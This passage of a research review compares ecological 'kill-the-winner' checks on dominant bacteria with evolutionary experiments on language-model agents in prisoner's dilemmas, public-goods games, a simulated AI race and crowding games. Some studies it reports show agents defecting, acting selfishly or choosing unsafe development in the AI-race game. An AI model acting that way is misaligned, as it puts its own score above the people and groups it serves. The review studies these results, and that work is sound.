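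The remaining cross-infections still had a large effect. Sometimes a slower-growing strain drove the fastest one extinct. In every such case, a single phage infected both, and the slower strain won because it was less vulnerable. As with the keystone predator, a shared enemy can change which competitor wins, but it lets both survive only within a narrow range of conditions. Diversity was highest when no phage infected more than one strain, and communities occasionally collapsed to a single strain. Faster-growing strains still lasted longer on average, so growth rate mattered more over the long run than the formula d/(βp) suggests.

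Protists sometimes eat viruses and infected bacteria. Miki and Yamamura (2005) argued in *Intraguild predation reduces bacterial species richness and loosens the viral loop* that this feeding weakens the viral check and lowers the number of bacterial species. They named this idea "kill the killer of the winner".

### Adding a virus in the laboratory

The most direct test is to grow the same community with and without a virus that attacks its most abundant species. Alseth, Custodio and colleagues (2024) did this in *The impact of phage and phage resistance on microbial community dynamics*, using four bacteria that infect people: *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, *Staphylococcus aureus*, *Acinetobacter baumannii* and *Burkholderia cenocepacia*. They grew every combination for ten days, moving one hundredth of each culture into fresh broth daily, with at least six replicates per treatment.

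Without the phage, *Pseudomonas* took over, and the other three species were extinct or nearly so by day 10. With a phage that infects only *Pseudomonas*, all four species generally survived and Shannon diversity stayed higher. This meets the standard of comparing outcomes with and without the check. However, *Acinetobacter*, which had no phage of its own in the experiment, became dominant instead, and *Pseudomonas* came close to extinction. The experiment supports the claim that a specialised enemy can stop a takeover, but it cannot show whether a full set of such enemies would hold several species in balance.

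*Pseudomonas* evolved resistance to the phage, mostly by altering the surface structure that the phage attaches to, and phage numbers fell sharply. Even then, *Pseudomonas* did not recover. To find out why, Alseth and colleagues tested it against each of its three competitors separately. It could invade all three, even when it started as one cell in 10,000. *Acinetobacter* had not become a better competitor during the experiment either. Something about the whole community kept *Pseudomonas* from recovering, possibly together with the disadvantages of its resistance. A temporary check can thus have a lasting effect, which tests on pairs of competitors may fail to predict.

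Ruan, Vinod and Johnson (2025), in *Phage-mediated peripheral kill-the-winner facilitates the maintenance of costly antibiotic resistance*, showed that a virus can favour the weaker competitor even when it infects both equally well. They mixed equal parts of a fast strain of *E. coli* and a slower, antibiotic-resistant one, then let the colony spread over an antibiotic-free plate. After ten days without phage, the slow strain covered less than 0.7 percent of the colony's area. With phage, a tetracycline-resistant strain covered nearly ten times as much as it did without phage, and its absolute numbers rose even though the whole colony shrank.

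The difference arises because fast-growing cells crowd the colony's edge, where food is plentiful but phages can reach them. The phages did not protect a streptomycin-resistant strain with a larger growth handicap, which failed to persist with or without them. The check in this experiment therefore had a kind of threshold that the steady-state equations lack.

### Which bacteria do enemies kill in the sea?

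Researchers cannot remove the viruses from a stretch of ocean as Paine removed starfish from a shore. Instead, they dilute seawater with filtered seawater, so that bacteria meet the organisms that kill them less often, and measure how much faster each kind of bacteria grows. Diluting with water filtered to remove protists but not viruses reduces only grazing, while using a finer filter that also removes viruses reduces both grazing and infection. The difference in growth between the two treatments gives an estimate of the viruses' effect.

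*Trade-Offs between Competitive Ability and Resistance to Top-Down Control in Marine Microbes* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports six such experiments, run on board ship. In all six, bacteria that grew faster without enemies were less resistant to protists and viruses combined, with correlations of −0.47 or stronger. With protists alone, the pattern was significant in four. Diluting both enemies left fewer kinds of bacteria and a less even mix. Diluting only the protists also reduced the number of kinds but had no clear effect on evenness. These results fit Thingstad's division of labour, in which viruses are the selective enemy, but the estimate for viruses is indirect because protists and viruses also affect each other.

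A larger study, *An Explicit Test of Kill the Winner* (2026), found a patchier pattern. Connors, Coker and colleagues ran 25 weekly dilution experiments over two summers near Palmer Station in Antarctica. They mixed whole seawater with five proportions of filtered water, from 0 to 100 percent, and left the bottles in the dark for 24 hours. They tracked each kind of bacterium separately by DNA sequencing and used its genes to predict how fast it could grow, so the prediction did not depend on what happened in the bottles.

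Only some of the fast growers suffered heavy losses. *Marinomonas*, with a predicted doubling time of 1.6 hours, was especially vulnerable to viruses just after algal blooms, and *Sulfitobacter* lost more to protists. Many other bacteria with predicted doubling times under five hours had only moderate losses. *Pelagibacter*, a slow grower with a doubling time of nine hours, had some of the heaviest losses. Connors and colleagues call this pattern "kill select winners" and suggest that a type of bacteria may need to be both fast-growing and abundant before viruses attack it heavily.

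The steady-state equations do not predict this. In the ten-strain example, viruses kill the fastest strain at a rate of 1.175 per cell and the slowest at 0.725, with the others in between, so every fast grower should be killed at a high rate. The boom-and-bust model fits better because its epidemics mostly strike whichever strains are abundant at the time. However, the predicted doubling times are only a relative guide, and a fast grower that was growing slowly that week would look like an exception.

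The experiments may also have counted at the wrong level, because Thingstad's later models treat the strain, not the species, as the group that a virus controls. Thingstad, Pree and colleagues point out that viruses then no longer directly control a species' abundance, and that strong evidence for or against the theory has been hard to obtain. By the formula d/(βp), a species with ten strains, each with its own virus, would be ten times as abundant as a species with one strain. If a regulator counted slightly different versions of one bargaining agent as separate strategies, that agent could likewise become more common by splitting into versions.

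### Piggyback-the-winner

Some viruses, called temperate phages, can spare their host. A temperate phage inserts its DNA into the bacterium's own and is copied whenever the cell divides, a state called lysogeny. It can later switch back to bursting cells. Silveira and Rohwer (2016), in *Piggyback-the-Winner in host-associated microbial communities*, argue that phages enter lysogeny most often where bacteria are abundant and growing fast. The inserted phage also blocks infection by closely related phages. A thriving host then escapes control just when kill-the-winner predicts the heaviest attack.

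The evidence comes largely from coral reefs in the Pacific and Atlantic. Reefs with more bacteria had fewer viruses per bacterium, and those viruses carried more of the genes that insert phage DNA into a host. In an analysis of 2,110 bacterial genomes, minimum doubling time was the trait, of those examined, most closely associated with how often bacteria carry inserted phage DNA.

The ratio of viruses to bacteria is poor evidence of whether viruses are piggybacking on their hosts or killing them. *Distinguishing Lytic and Temperate Infection Dynamics in the Environment* (Tripathi, Barber-Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared a piggyback model with two models in which viruses always kill, using 10,000 random sets of parameters for each. In all three, the number of viruses per host fell as hosts became more abundant. *Ecosystem health shapes viral ecology in peatland soils* (2025) reports that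 virus abundance rose with host abundance at a slope below 1, for example 0.57 to 0.81 in one major group of soil bacteria, and interprets this as a sign of piggybacking. The model comparison suggests that such a pattern cannot distinguish piggybacking from killing.

Adding nutrients can. Let K be the density of bacteria that the food supply could support. In the basic killing model, with one host and one virus, the host settles at d/(βp) as before, however large K is. In the piggyback model, viruses reproduce less when the host is far below K and so growing quickly. Their production is multiplied by N/K, where N is the host's density, and the steady state becomes

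N = √(Kd/(βp))

In the piggyback model, the host population doubles if food quadruples. In the killing models, extra food doesn't make the host more abundant, but it does make the populations less stable. The piggyback formula for host abundance, like those in the killing models, doesn't include growth rate, so faster growth alone produces more viruses but no more hosts.

In Antarctica, Connors and colleagues looked for phages lying dormant inside bacteria, a state called lysogeny, by treating seawater each week with a chemical that makes such phages burst out of their hosts. Virus numbers never rose significantly above those in untreated water, which suggests that lysogeny was rare there. Silveira and Rohwer consider this kind of test biased, so it may have missed some dormant phages. The review *The Life Cycle Transitions of Temperate Phages* (2022) notes that many studies have challenged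 piggyback-the-winner while a growing number support it, and that it may operate together with kill-the-winner. Where piggybacking prevails, according to the review, dominant bacteria should persist and diversity should fall.

In the model in *Lytic/Lysogenic Transition as a Life-History Switch* (Roughgarden, 2024), a virus stops killing its hosts when its population grows faster inside living hosts than by bursting them. Enforcers among AI agents could face a similar choice. A firm that makes money from exploits against the leading bargaining strategy might earn more by selling protection to that strategy's users, and selling protection would become more attractive as the number of users grew.

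## What happens among language-model agents when nothing checks the winner

A check on dominance is useful only if one strategy would otherwise take over. Several research groups, most of them using the same game, have let language-model agents compete and copied the ones that did best, without penalizing the leader.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 points and the cooperator earns none. In a single round, a player earns more points by defecting, whatever the other player does.

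Defection takes over even though its payoff falls as it spreads. Suppose a share x of the population defects and everyone plays one round with a random partner. A defector earns 5 − 4x on average and a cooperator earns 3 − 3x. Both payoffs fall as x rises, but the defector's lead is 2 − x, which never drops below 1.

Players can retaliate when the game is repeated. The strategy Tit-for-Tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If a match has a probability p of ending after each round, then against Tit-for-Tat a player who always cooperates earns 3/p on average, and one who always defects earns 5 + (1 − p)/p. At p = 10 percent, cooperation earns 30 points and defection 14. At 25 percent, the figures are 12 and 8. At 75 percent, defection earns more, 5.3 points to 4, because most matches end before Tit-for-Tat can retaliate.

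### Tournaments in which winners multiply

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in tournaments against ten classic strategies, including Tit-for-Tat, a "Bayesian" player that guesses its opponent's strategy from past moves, and a player that moves at random. Most tournaments began with two copies of each of twelve types, and all 24 agents played each other. To set each type's new number of copies, the researchers divided its average points per move by the average across types, squared the result, multiplied it by the current number of copies and rounded to a whole number. Each tournament had five phases, so they updated the numbers four times.

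The older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A final tournament added Claude 3 Haiku and began with four copies each of five types. Strategic diversity here means the number of types left and the largest type's share of the population.

| Language models | Chance of a match ending after each round | Types left | Share of the largest type |
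|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 8 of 12 | 25% |
| Older | 25% | 12 of 12 | 13% |
| Newer | 10% | 10 of 12 | 29% |
| Newer | 25% | 12 of 12 | 8% |
| Newer | 75% | 2 of 12 | 67% |
| Newer, with a random player added back each phase | 10% | 9 of 12 | 17% |
| Three models, the Bayesian player and a random player | 10% | 4 of 5 | 30% |

Only the tournament with very short matches came close to collapse. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2 percent of its moves there and grew from 2 agents to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96 percent of its moves and had disappeared by the third phase. The other eight survivors played Suspicious Tit-for-Tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent, so it always defects against an agent that always defects. The population still nominally had two types, but nearly every agent defected in nearly every round.

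The coexistence in longer matches is weaker evidence than it looks. With the newer models and a 25 percent chance of ending, no type gained or lost an agent, which Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret as an equilibrium. But under their rounding rule, a type with two copies gains a third only if it scores about 12 percent above average, and loses one only if it scores about 13 percent below. Smaller advantages, which would accumulate in a large population, had no effect. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, and four rounds of copying may be too few to show a slow takeover. In the newer models' tournament with a 10 percent chance of ending, the Bayesian player was still gaining an agent per phase when the tournament stopped.

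### The Moran process and models from four Chinese laboratories

Other studies use the Moran process, a standard model of selection in a population of fixed size, and run it until one type is left. At each step, one agent copies itself, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. Higher-scoring agents are more likely to copy themselves. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) applied this method to ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

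*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1. For each of three prompts, each model described 75 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in plain language: 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral. The first prompt explained the game directly, the second disguised it as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, and the third asked the model to criticise and rewrite its own strategies. GPT-5.4 Mini turned all the descriptions into programs, so differences in coding skill between the four models could not affect the results. The programs then played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds.

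Each evolving population had 12 agents. Each agent had one of the three attitudes and drew a random program with that attitude for every match. Populations started with either four agents of each attitude or eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. In half the conditions, every move had a 10 percent chance of flipping to its opposite. Four laboratories, three prompts and two starting mixes, each with and without flipped moves, made 48 conditions, and Zúñiga Bolívar ran each 500 times. The table averages the results over the 12 combinations of laboratory and prompt, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

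| Start (aggressive, cooperative, neutral) | Flipped moves | Runs ending all aggressive | Runs ending all cooperative | Runs ending all neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | none | 13% (1–23) | 44% (37–49) | 43% (32–53) |
| 4, 4, 4 | 10% | 35% (25–44) | 32% (23–40) | 33% (28–37) |
| 8, 2, 2 | none | 42% (17–70) | 29% (16–44) | 28% (15–39) |
| 8, 2, 2 | 10% | 68% (55–80) | 16% (10–24) | 16% (11–23) |

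*Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies* (Souza, Ferreira and Neves, 2018) explains that if payoffs had no effect, a type that starts with i of N agents would take over with probability i/N. Chance alone would therefore produce an all-aggressive population in 33 percent of runs from an even start and in 67 percent from an aggressive majority. Without flipped moves, aggression usually won less often than that, so selection worked against it. With flipped moves, the averages nearly equal the chance rates, although individual combinations fall above or below them. These random errors probably make it harder for cooperators to keep cooperating with each other, which removes most of their advantage.

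The results also differ between models from different laboratories. From an even start with the direct prompt and no flipped moves, aggression took over in 1 percent of runs for Qwen3-Max, 2 percent for Kimi K2.5, 8 percent for GLM-5.1 and 9 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. When Zúñiga Bolívar had a different model convert a tenth of the strategies into programs, the share of runs that aggression took over changed by at most 4 percentage points.

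Western models gave similar results. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the population started evenly split and no moves were flipped, aggression took over in 2 to 27 percent of runs. When aggressive agents started in the majority and moves were flipped, they took over in 52 to 77 percent.

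### How much of the collapse the method builds in

All of these runs ended with a single type, but the Moran process guarantees that. As Souza and colleagues note, a finite population without mutation always becomes uniform, because chance eventually eliminates all types but one. Uniform final populations therefore can't show whether competition causes collapse.

They can even make a working check look harmful. In the earlier worked example, strategy A earns 1.0, strategy B earns 0.8, and a penalty of 0.5 times each strategy's share holds A at 70 percent. In a Moran process with these payoffs and six agents of each type, A takes over in 93 percent of runs, compared with 79 percent without the penalty. This happens because the penalty protects either strategy when it is rare. A lone user of A earns almost three times as much after the penalty as each user of B, so A rarely dies out. Chance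 usually eliminates B instead, because B is the smaller group at the balance point.

The time to takeover is more informative. In this example, the penalty lengthens it from an average of about 85 replacements to about 141. *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* shows that if two strategies would coexist in an infinite population, the time until one takes over grows exponentially with population size. With the payoffs above, it grows roughly as e^(0.07N), where N is the number of agents. That factor is about 2 for 12 agents and more than 10³⁰ for 1,000, so a check that barely matters in a population of 12 could preserve both strategies indefinitely in a real market.

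Testing whether each type spreads when rare avoids the problem, because the result does not depend on how a run ends. Zúñiga Bolívar reports payoffs for the Chinese models, from matches without flipped moves, that allow this test for aggressive and cooperative agents. In all twelve combinations of laboratory and prompt, aggression cannot spread when rare, because an aggressive agent among cooperative ones earns 1.0 to 2.5 points a round, while cooperative agents earn 2.7 to 3.0 from each other. In eight combinations, a cooperative agent among aggressive ones earns more than the aggressive agents earn from each other, so cooperation should take over from almost any starting mix. In the other four, neither type can spread when rare, and which one wins depends on the starting mix. For Qwen3-Max with the direct prompt, however, the difference was only 0.001 points.

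Aggressive and cooperative agents can coexist stably only if each type spreads when rare, which happens in none of the twelve combinations. A large population with these payoffs would therefore also end up with only one of the two types, so this collapse does not depend on the Moran process.

The collapse to one type among cooperative and neutral agents is mostly an artifact of the method. With the direct prompt, agents of these two types from all four laboratories almost always cooperated with each other. Both types therefore earned about 3 points a round, and which one survived was mostly a matter of chance. The collapse also has little practical effect, because populations of either type behave almost identically.

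A population with a single attitude can still contain many strategies, since each attitude covers 25 programs. How much these differ depends on the model and the prompt. The 25 programs that Qwen3-Max wrote for each attitude under the direct prompt cooperated about equally often, but when GLM-5.1 rewrote its own strategies, their cooperation rates varied widely. The Moran runs do not show whether one of the 25 programs would have displaced the rest, because agents kept drawing from the full set.

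### Larger populations and a steady supply of alternatives

If mutation, meaning occasional random changes of strategy, is frequent enough, the population is no longer guaranteed to become uniform. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) notes that populations are almost always uniform when mutation is very rare. This is because each new strategy either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives.

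Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who imitate higher-scoring peers. Each user chose Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini and instructed their agent to be either selfish or collective-minded, giving six possible combinations. The simulation also included mutation, so a user's model and instruction each had a 0.25 percent chance of changing at random in each generation. The agents played three games in which restraint benefits the group but lowers the individual's score. The results are averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in 100 runs.

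| Game | Most common set-up in groups of 4 | Most common set-up in groups of 64 | Selfish agents in groups of 4 | Selfish agents in groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a fund that benefits everyone | Gemini, selfish (27%) | GPT, selfish (65%) | 60% | 89% |
| Averting a disaster if at least half contribute | GPT, selfish (38%) | GPT, selfish (80%) | 82% | 91% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | Gemini, collective (43%) | Claude, selfish (38%) | 44% | 81% |

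In large groups, selfish agents took over most of the population, although nothing in the method required it. In the fund game, agents in groups of 64 achieved only 4 percent of the possible gain in welfare, compared with 65 percent in groups of 4. Small groups sometimes, and large groups almost never, consist entirely of collective-minded agents, whose high earnings then attract imitators.

The minority set-ups in these populations may have persisted without any protection. Random mutation kept resupplying them, and imitation in this model favours higher earners only mildly, so a losing set-up can keep a noticeable share. To find out whether the set-ups would coexist, Willis and colleagues would need to lower the mutation rate step by step in a large population. If the minority shares shrank with the mutation rate, mutation was maintaining them, but if they stayed the same, something in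 the game was favouring rare set-ups.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested newer models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to contribute a total of 120 units. If they fall short, each may lose all their remaining units. Players in the same game face the same risk, so whoever contributes least has the highest expected payoff unless total loss is certain.

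The model that selection favoured depended on the size of the population. With six agents, all playing in the same game, selection favoured the model that contributed least. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups and a moderate or high risk of loss, it favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share. Huynh and colleagues assumed that mutation is rare, which makes their populations uniform. Their results therefore show which model would win, and that the winner can change as a market grows, but not whether several models could coexist.

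### Program-writing agents

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents, all based on the open-weight model Kimi K2, wrote programs that could read an opponent's code before playing. Under the replicator equation, a single type took over in each of their two games. This result is more informative than the end of a Moran run, because the replicator equation describes an infinite population in which a stable mix is possible.

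The coin-collecting game, which payoff maximisers won, also shows that a winning strategy need not be good for the population. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour. However, the payoffs came from only ten runs of each pairing, and the analysis assumes that each type's average payoffs stay fixed. Agents that keep rewriting their programs to exploit the current leader could change those payoffs.

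### When agents are alike before selection begins

A population can also lack variety from the start. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared language models with people in a simulated race to develop AI. In each round, two companies choose between safe development and unsafe development, which is faster and earns more in that round. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points, but risks losing everything it has earned. That risk grows with the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

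Pham and colleagues analysed the first five rounds played by 340 people and by 60 players from each of seven models. A clustering algorithm found eleven common patterns of play, all of which occurred among the people. Claude Opus 5 always followed one of two patterns, and Claude Sonnet 5 followed one of two in 93 percent of cases. GPT-5-nano followed one of three in 95 percent, but about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games matched none of the common patterns. The other three models were Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

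This compares many different people with repeated copies of one model, so it is not surprising that the people varied more. The comparison is still relevant to markets in which thousands of firms use the same model. But the models differed considerably from each other. On average, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development in 17 percent of rounds, people in 56 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 83 percent. A market that used all seven models would therefore start with more variety than a market that used one.

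Selection could then remove that variety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which supplied the human data, also models the evolution of four strategies in the same race, with some mutation. As selection grows stronger, the population concentrates on one strategy. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, that strategy is to always choose unsafe development. At 60 percent, it is to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 percent, it is to start safe and then copy the rival. The language models did not evolve in this way, because Pham and colleagues only prompted them to play.

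Asking a model to invent new strategies may not restore much variety either. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite programs without selection. The programs still converged on recurring forms and became less diverse, across different prompts, starting programs and model families. If most agents run on one model, there may therefore be few alternatives to benefit from a penalty on the leading strategy.

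## Language-model agents rewarded for choosing differently

In the worked example with strategies A and B, some owners switch to B when they notice that A now earns less, and they don't need to understand the penalty to do so. Agents that can reason about a penalty might respond sooner, by predicting which choices will be crowded and avoiding them. Several experiments have tested this by rewarding language models for choosing differently from each other, or by penalizing crowded choices.

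### Matching a partner or differing from one

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models and 301 people the same twelve requests, each for one example of something such as a city, a colour, a disease or a letter of the alphabet. In the picking treatment, any valid answer would do. In the coordination treatment, participants earned a reward only if they gave the same answer as a randomly chosen partner, and in the divergence treatment, only if they gave a different one. People were paired with other people and could win a dollar, while models were paired with other models and received only a description of a reward. Each model answered each request 50 times per treatment in separate conversations, producing 28,800 answers in total.

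The measure of diversity is the agreement rate, the probability that two independent participants give the same answer. If a model gives answer k with probability pₖ, two copies of it agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + … A model that always gives the same answer has an agreement rate of 100 percent, and one that chooses evenly among four answers has a rate of 25 percent.

The divergence treatment is a simple density-dependent check. If a share x of the possible partners answer "Paris", an agent that answers "Paris" is rewarded with probability 1 − x, so every answer is rewarded less often as it becomes more common.

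| Treatment | People | Copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Reward for differing | 3.5% | 27% | 9% |

Ballestero and colleagues use "primary algorithmic monoculture" for similarity that exists without any incentive, and "strategic algorithmic monoculture" for agents making their choices more or less similar in response to one. The models showed both. When rewarded for differing, copies of one model cut their agreement by about half, but people cut theirs by three quarters from a much lower starting point. An agreement rate of 27 percent is equivalent to choosing evenly among about four answers, and 3.5 percent to choosing evenly among about 29.

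The reward affected some models much more than others. Gemma 3 27B's answers matched 92 percent of the time in the picking treatment and 93 percent when differing earned the reward, so the reward had no visible effect on it. Claude Sonnet 4's rate dropped from 89 to 26 percent. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 11 percent, still about three times the human rate. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did better on average than those that do not. Ballestero and colleagues collected the answers in November 2025, so newer models may do better.

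The models' written reasoning suggests that most of them understood the task. In the divergence treatment, they mainly discussed choosing something obscure, or something more obscure than their partner would choose. They could also list many valid answers when asked. But two copies that use the same reasoning to look for an obscure city will often choose the same one.

### Choosing at random

An agent doesn't need to predict its partner if it can choose at random. Ballestero and colleagues show that an agent choosing evenly among n answers differs from its partner with probability (n − 1)/n, whatever the partner does. If the agent is choosing among 100 cities, the probability is 99 percent. Without randomness, two copies of an agent given the same prompt always give the same answer.

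Language models generate text by randomly sampling each word or word fragment from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how evenly that distribution spreads over the options. When Ballestero and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten of the models, the lowest temperature raised agreement in all three treatments. The highest temperature lowered agreement, but not by a statistically significant amount, and people were still better at choosing differently.

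One likely reason is that the models' probabilities are heavily concentrated on a few answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100 answered 42 in 78 percent of cases. When 42 was ruled out, it answered 37 in 52 percent of cases. Models from five other families favoured numbers of their own.

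Newer models have the same weakness. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, such as one quarter and three quarters. None matched the probabilities reliably, even with a record of its earlier choices. They came much closer when Foster gave them a tool that returned random numbers.

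The tool helped less when the models had to work out the right probabilities themselves. Foster used a game in which one player wins if the two players' choices match and the other wins if they differ. Raising the first player's prize for one option should not change how often that player chooses it, because a good opponent will expect the player to be tempted. With the largest prize and no tool, the models chose the tempting option in at least 95 percent of replies, much as people had in an earlier experiment. Even with the tool, an opponent could still exploit most of the models.

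Ballestero and colleagues also asked models to list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random. Copies that did this agreed 12 percent of the time, less than half the original rate. Agreement fell to 4 percent, close to the human rate, when the copies used different procedures, with one listing answers first and the other receiving only the instructions to differ.

Giving copies different personas helped too, though not enough to match people. The personas were based on the age, occupation and other traits of the human participants. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy had little effect on average, but it significantly helped models that do not write out their reasoning.

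### Competing for scarce capacity

Naming cities is a one-off task with no feedback. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) simulates seven agents that repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource, such as charging points for electric cars. The resource can serve C agents at once. If C or fewer try to use it, those that try score +1 and those that hold back score −1. If more than C try, the resource is overloaded and the scores reverse.

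The agents know neither C nor how many agents there are, and see only how many tried in recent rounds. Each runs a small, old language model, such as GPT-2, with 124 to 410 million parameters. The model predicts the next number in the series, and a separate program uses its probabilities to calculate P, the predicted chance that demand will not exceed C. The agent then tries to use the resource with probability

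dP + (1 − d)(1 − P)

where d is the agent's disposition. An agent with d = 1 follows the prediction, and one with d = 0 does the opposite. If P is 0.1, the follower tries 10 percent of the time and its opposite 90 percent.

Johnson varied four things:

- nature, meaning whether the agents run the same language model or different ones
- nurture, meaning whether they adjust d by trial and error
- culture, meaning whether they form groups, which Johnson calls tribes, with others of similar disposition
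- scarcity, meaning the size of C.

In the simplest population, used as a benchmark, every agent flips a biased coin and tries with probability C/7. This population had the fewest overloads when C was below about half the number of agents. Identical models that learned had the most, because they could all move together. When C was 4 or more, different models that learned did best. In populations of 11 and 15 agents, the crossover also came when C was near half the number of agents.

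At C = 1, the population with different models, learning and groups overloaded the resource in 91.5 percent of rounds, compared with about 26 percent for coin-flippers under the binomial formula. Followers in that population still won 84.2 percent of the time, presumably because they held back when their models predicted no room, while agents with the opposite disposition tried to use the resource.

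The seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three within about 50 rounds, with one left over. Three agents that move together still overload a resource with room for one or two. But groups can help when capacity is scarce, because a group is smaller than all seven agents moving together. At a capacity of two (C = 2), letting agents form groups reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points. When capacity was plentiful, groups made overload slightly worse. To prevent overload, the agents therefore have to differ in a way that fits the available capacity.

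Johnson concludes that seven cars sharing two charging points should run identical, cheap software. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, because the coin-flippers' probability is set to match C and the number of agents, which the other agents do not know. Cheap software without that information might do no better. Overload rates also overstate how well the more sophisticated agents perform when capacity is plentiful. At C = 5, coin-flippers would overload the resource about 36 percent of the time, while the sophisticated populations almost never did. But average demand among agents in groups stayed at three or four, so they avoided overload partly by leaving capacity unused.

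Commercial models also did worse than coin-flipping. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar game and told the agents both the capacity and the number of players. With four agents and room for two, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds and smaller models in 53.8 percent. Coin-flipping would overload it in 31.25 percent. The runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities assigned in the prompts, so model size may not explain why the larger models did worse than the smaller ones.

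The agents' personalities had a large effect. Mori and Johnson had three agents share a resource with room for one, and told all three to be contrarian and do the opposite of what most people would do. The agents overloaded the resource in 70 percent of rounds, compared with about 26 percent for coin-flippers. Three cautious agents overloaded it in 25 percent of rounds, and three optimists in 89 percent. The contrarian result shows that telling every agent to avoid the crowd can cause crowding.

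### A penalty that every agent can see

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested a penalty that rises directly with crowding. Fifty copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads every day. The trip took 20 + 80x minutes on a road chosen by a share x of the agents. The average trip takes 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 60.8 minutes if each flips a coin. The agents knew the rules and could see their own travel times from the previous five days.

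Neither road has an advantage, so even a weak penalty should have balanced the traffic between them. Instead, nearly every agent switched roads every day, and the average trip took 96 minutes. The replicator equation assumes that a few agents switch at a time and that payoffs adjust before the rest follow. When fifty copies all switch overnight, the crowd moves to the other road.

Announcing which road had been less crowded reduced the average trip to 64 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues then added a sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the announcement and switch to that road, which might congest it. About 96 percent of the agents used the same road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from about 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, yet the pattern lasted all 100 rounds. In their stated reasons, the agents usually mentioned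 that others would switch.

The effect depends on the model. Claude Haiku and Gemini also avoided the recommended road more after the warning, but did not converge on one road. Neither did GPT-5.4 mini with its reasoning mode on. Groups of 20 people stayed near an even split when given the same announcement and warning. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, and averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

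### Why learning may not separate identical agents

Training agents to adjust to the penalty might help, but Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove in *The Symmetry Trap*, a 2026 conference paper, that training alone cannot separate agents that start out identical and update in the same way. The result applies to symmetric games that reward players for choosing differently, and to agents that learn by gradient updates, which are small adjustments in the direction that raises expected reward.

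A game with two players and two options, A and B, shows why. Both players earn 1 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. If one chooses A with probability p and the other with probability q, their expected reward is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Each player's gradient update is then

dp/dt = 1 − 2q

dq/dt = 1 − 2p

If p equals q, the two updates are the same, so the players stay identical. If both start at 0.9, they move towards 0.5, and their chance of earning the reward rises from 18 percent to 50 percent, where it stays.

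If p and q differ, subtracting one equation from the other gives

d(p − q)/dt = 2(p − q)

so the difference grows exponentially. Players that start at 0.505 and 0.495 reach 1 and 0 after about 2.3 units of time. One then always chooses A, the other always chooses B, and they earn the reward every time.

The point where both probabilities are 0.5 is a saddle point. Identical learners approach it, but in this small example any difference between learners is enough to move them away. Karuturi and colleagues derive a threshold, δ*, below which differences between agents' architectures do not help. They report sharp changes at the predicted thresholds in experiments that included language models playing Hawk-Dove, a game in which two players do badly if both insist on a prize.

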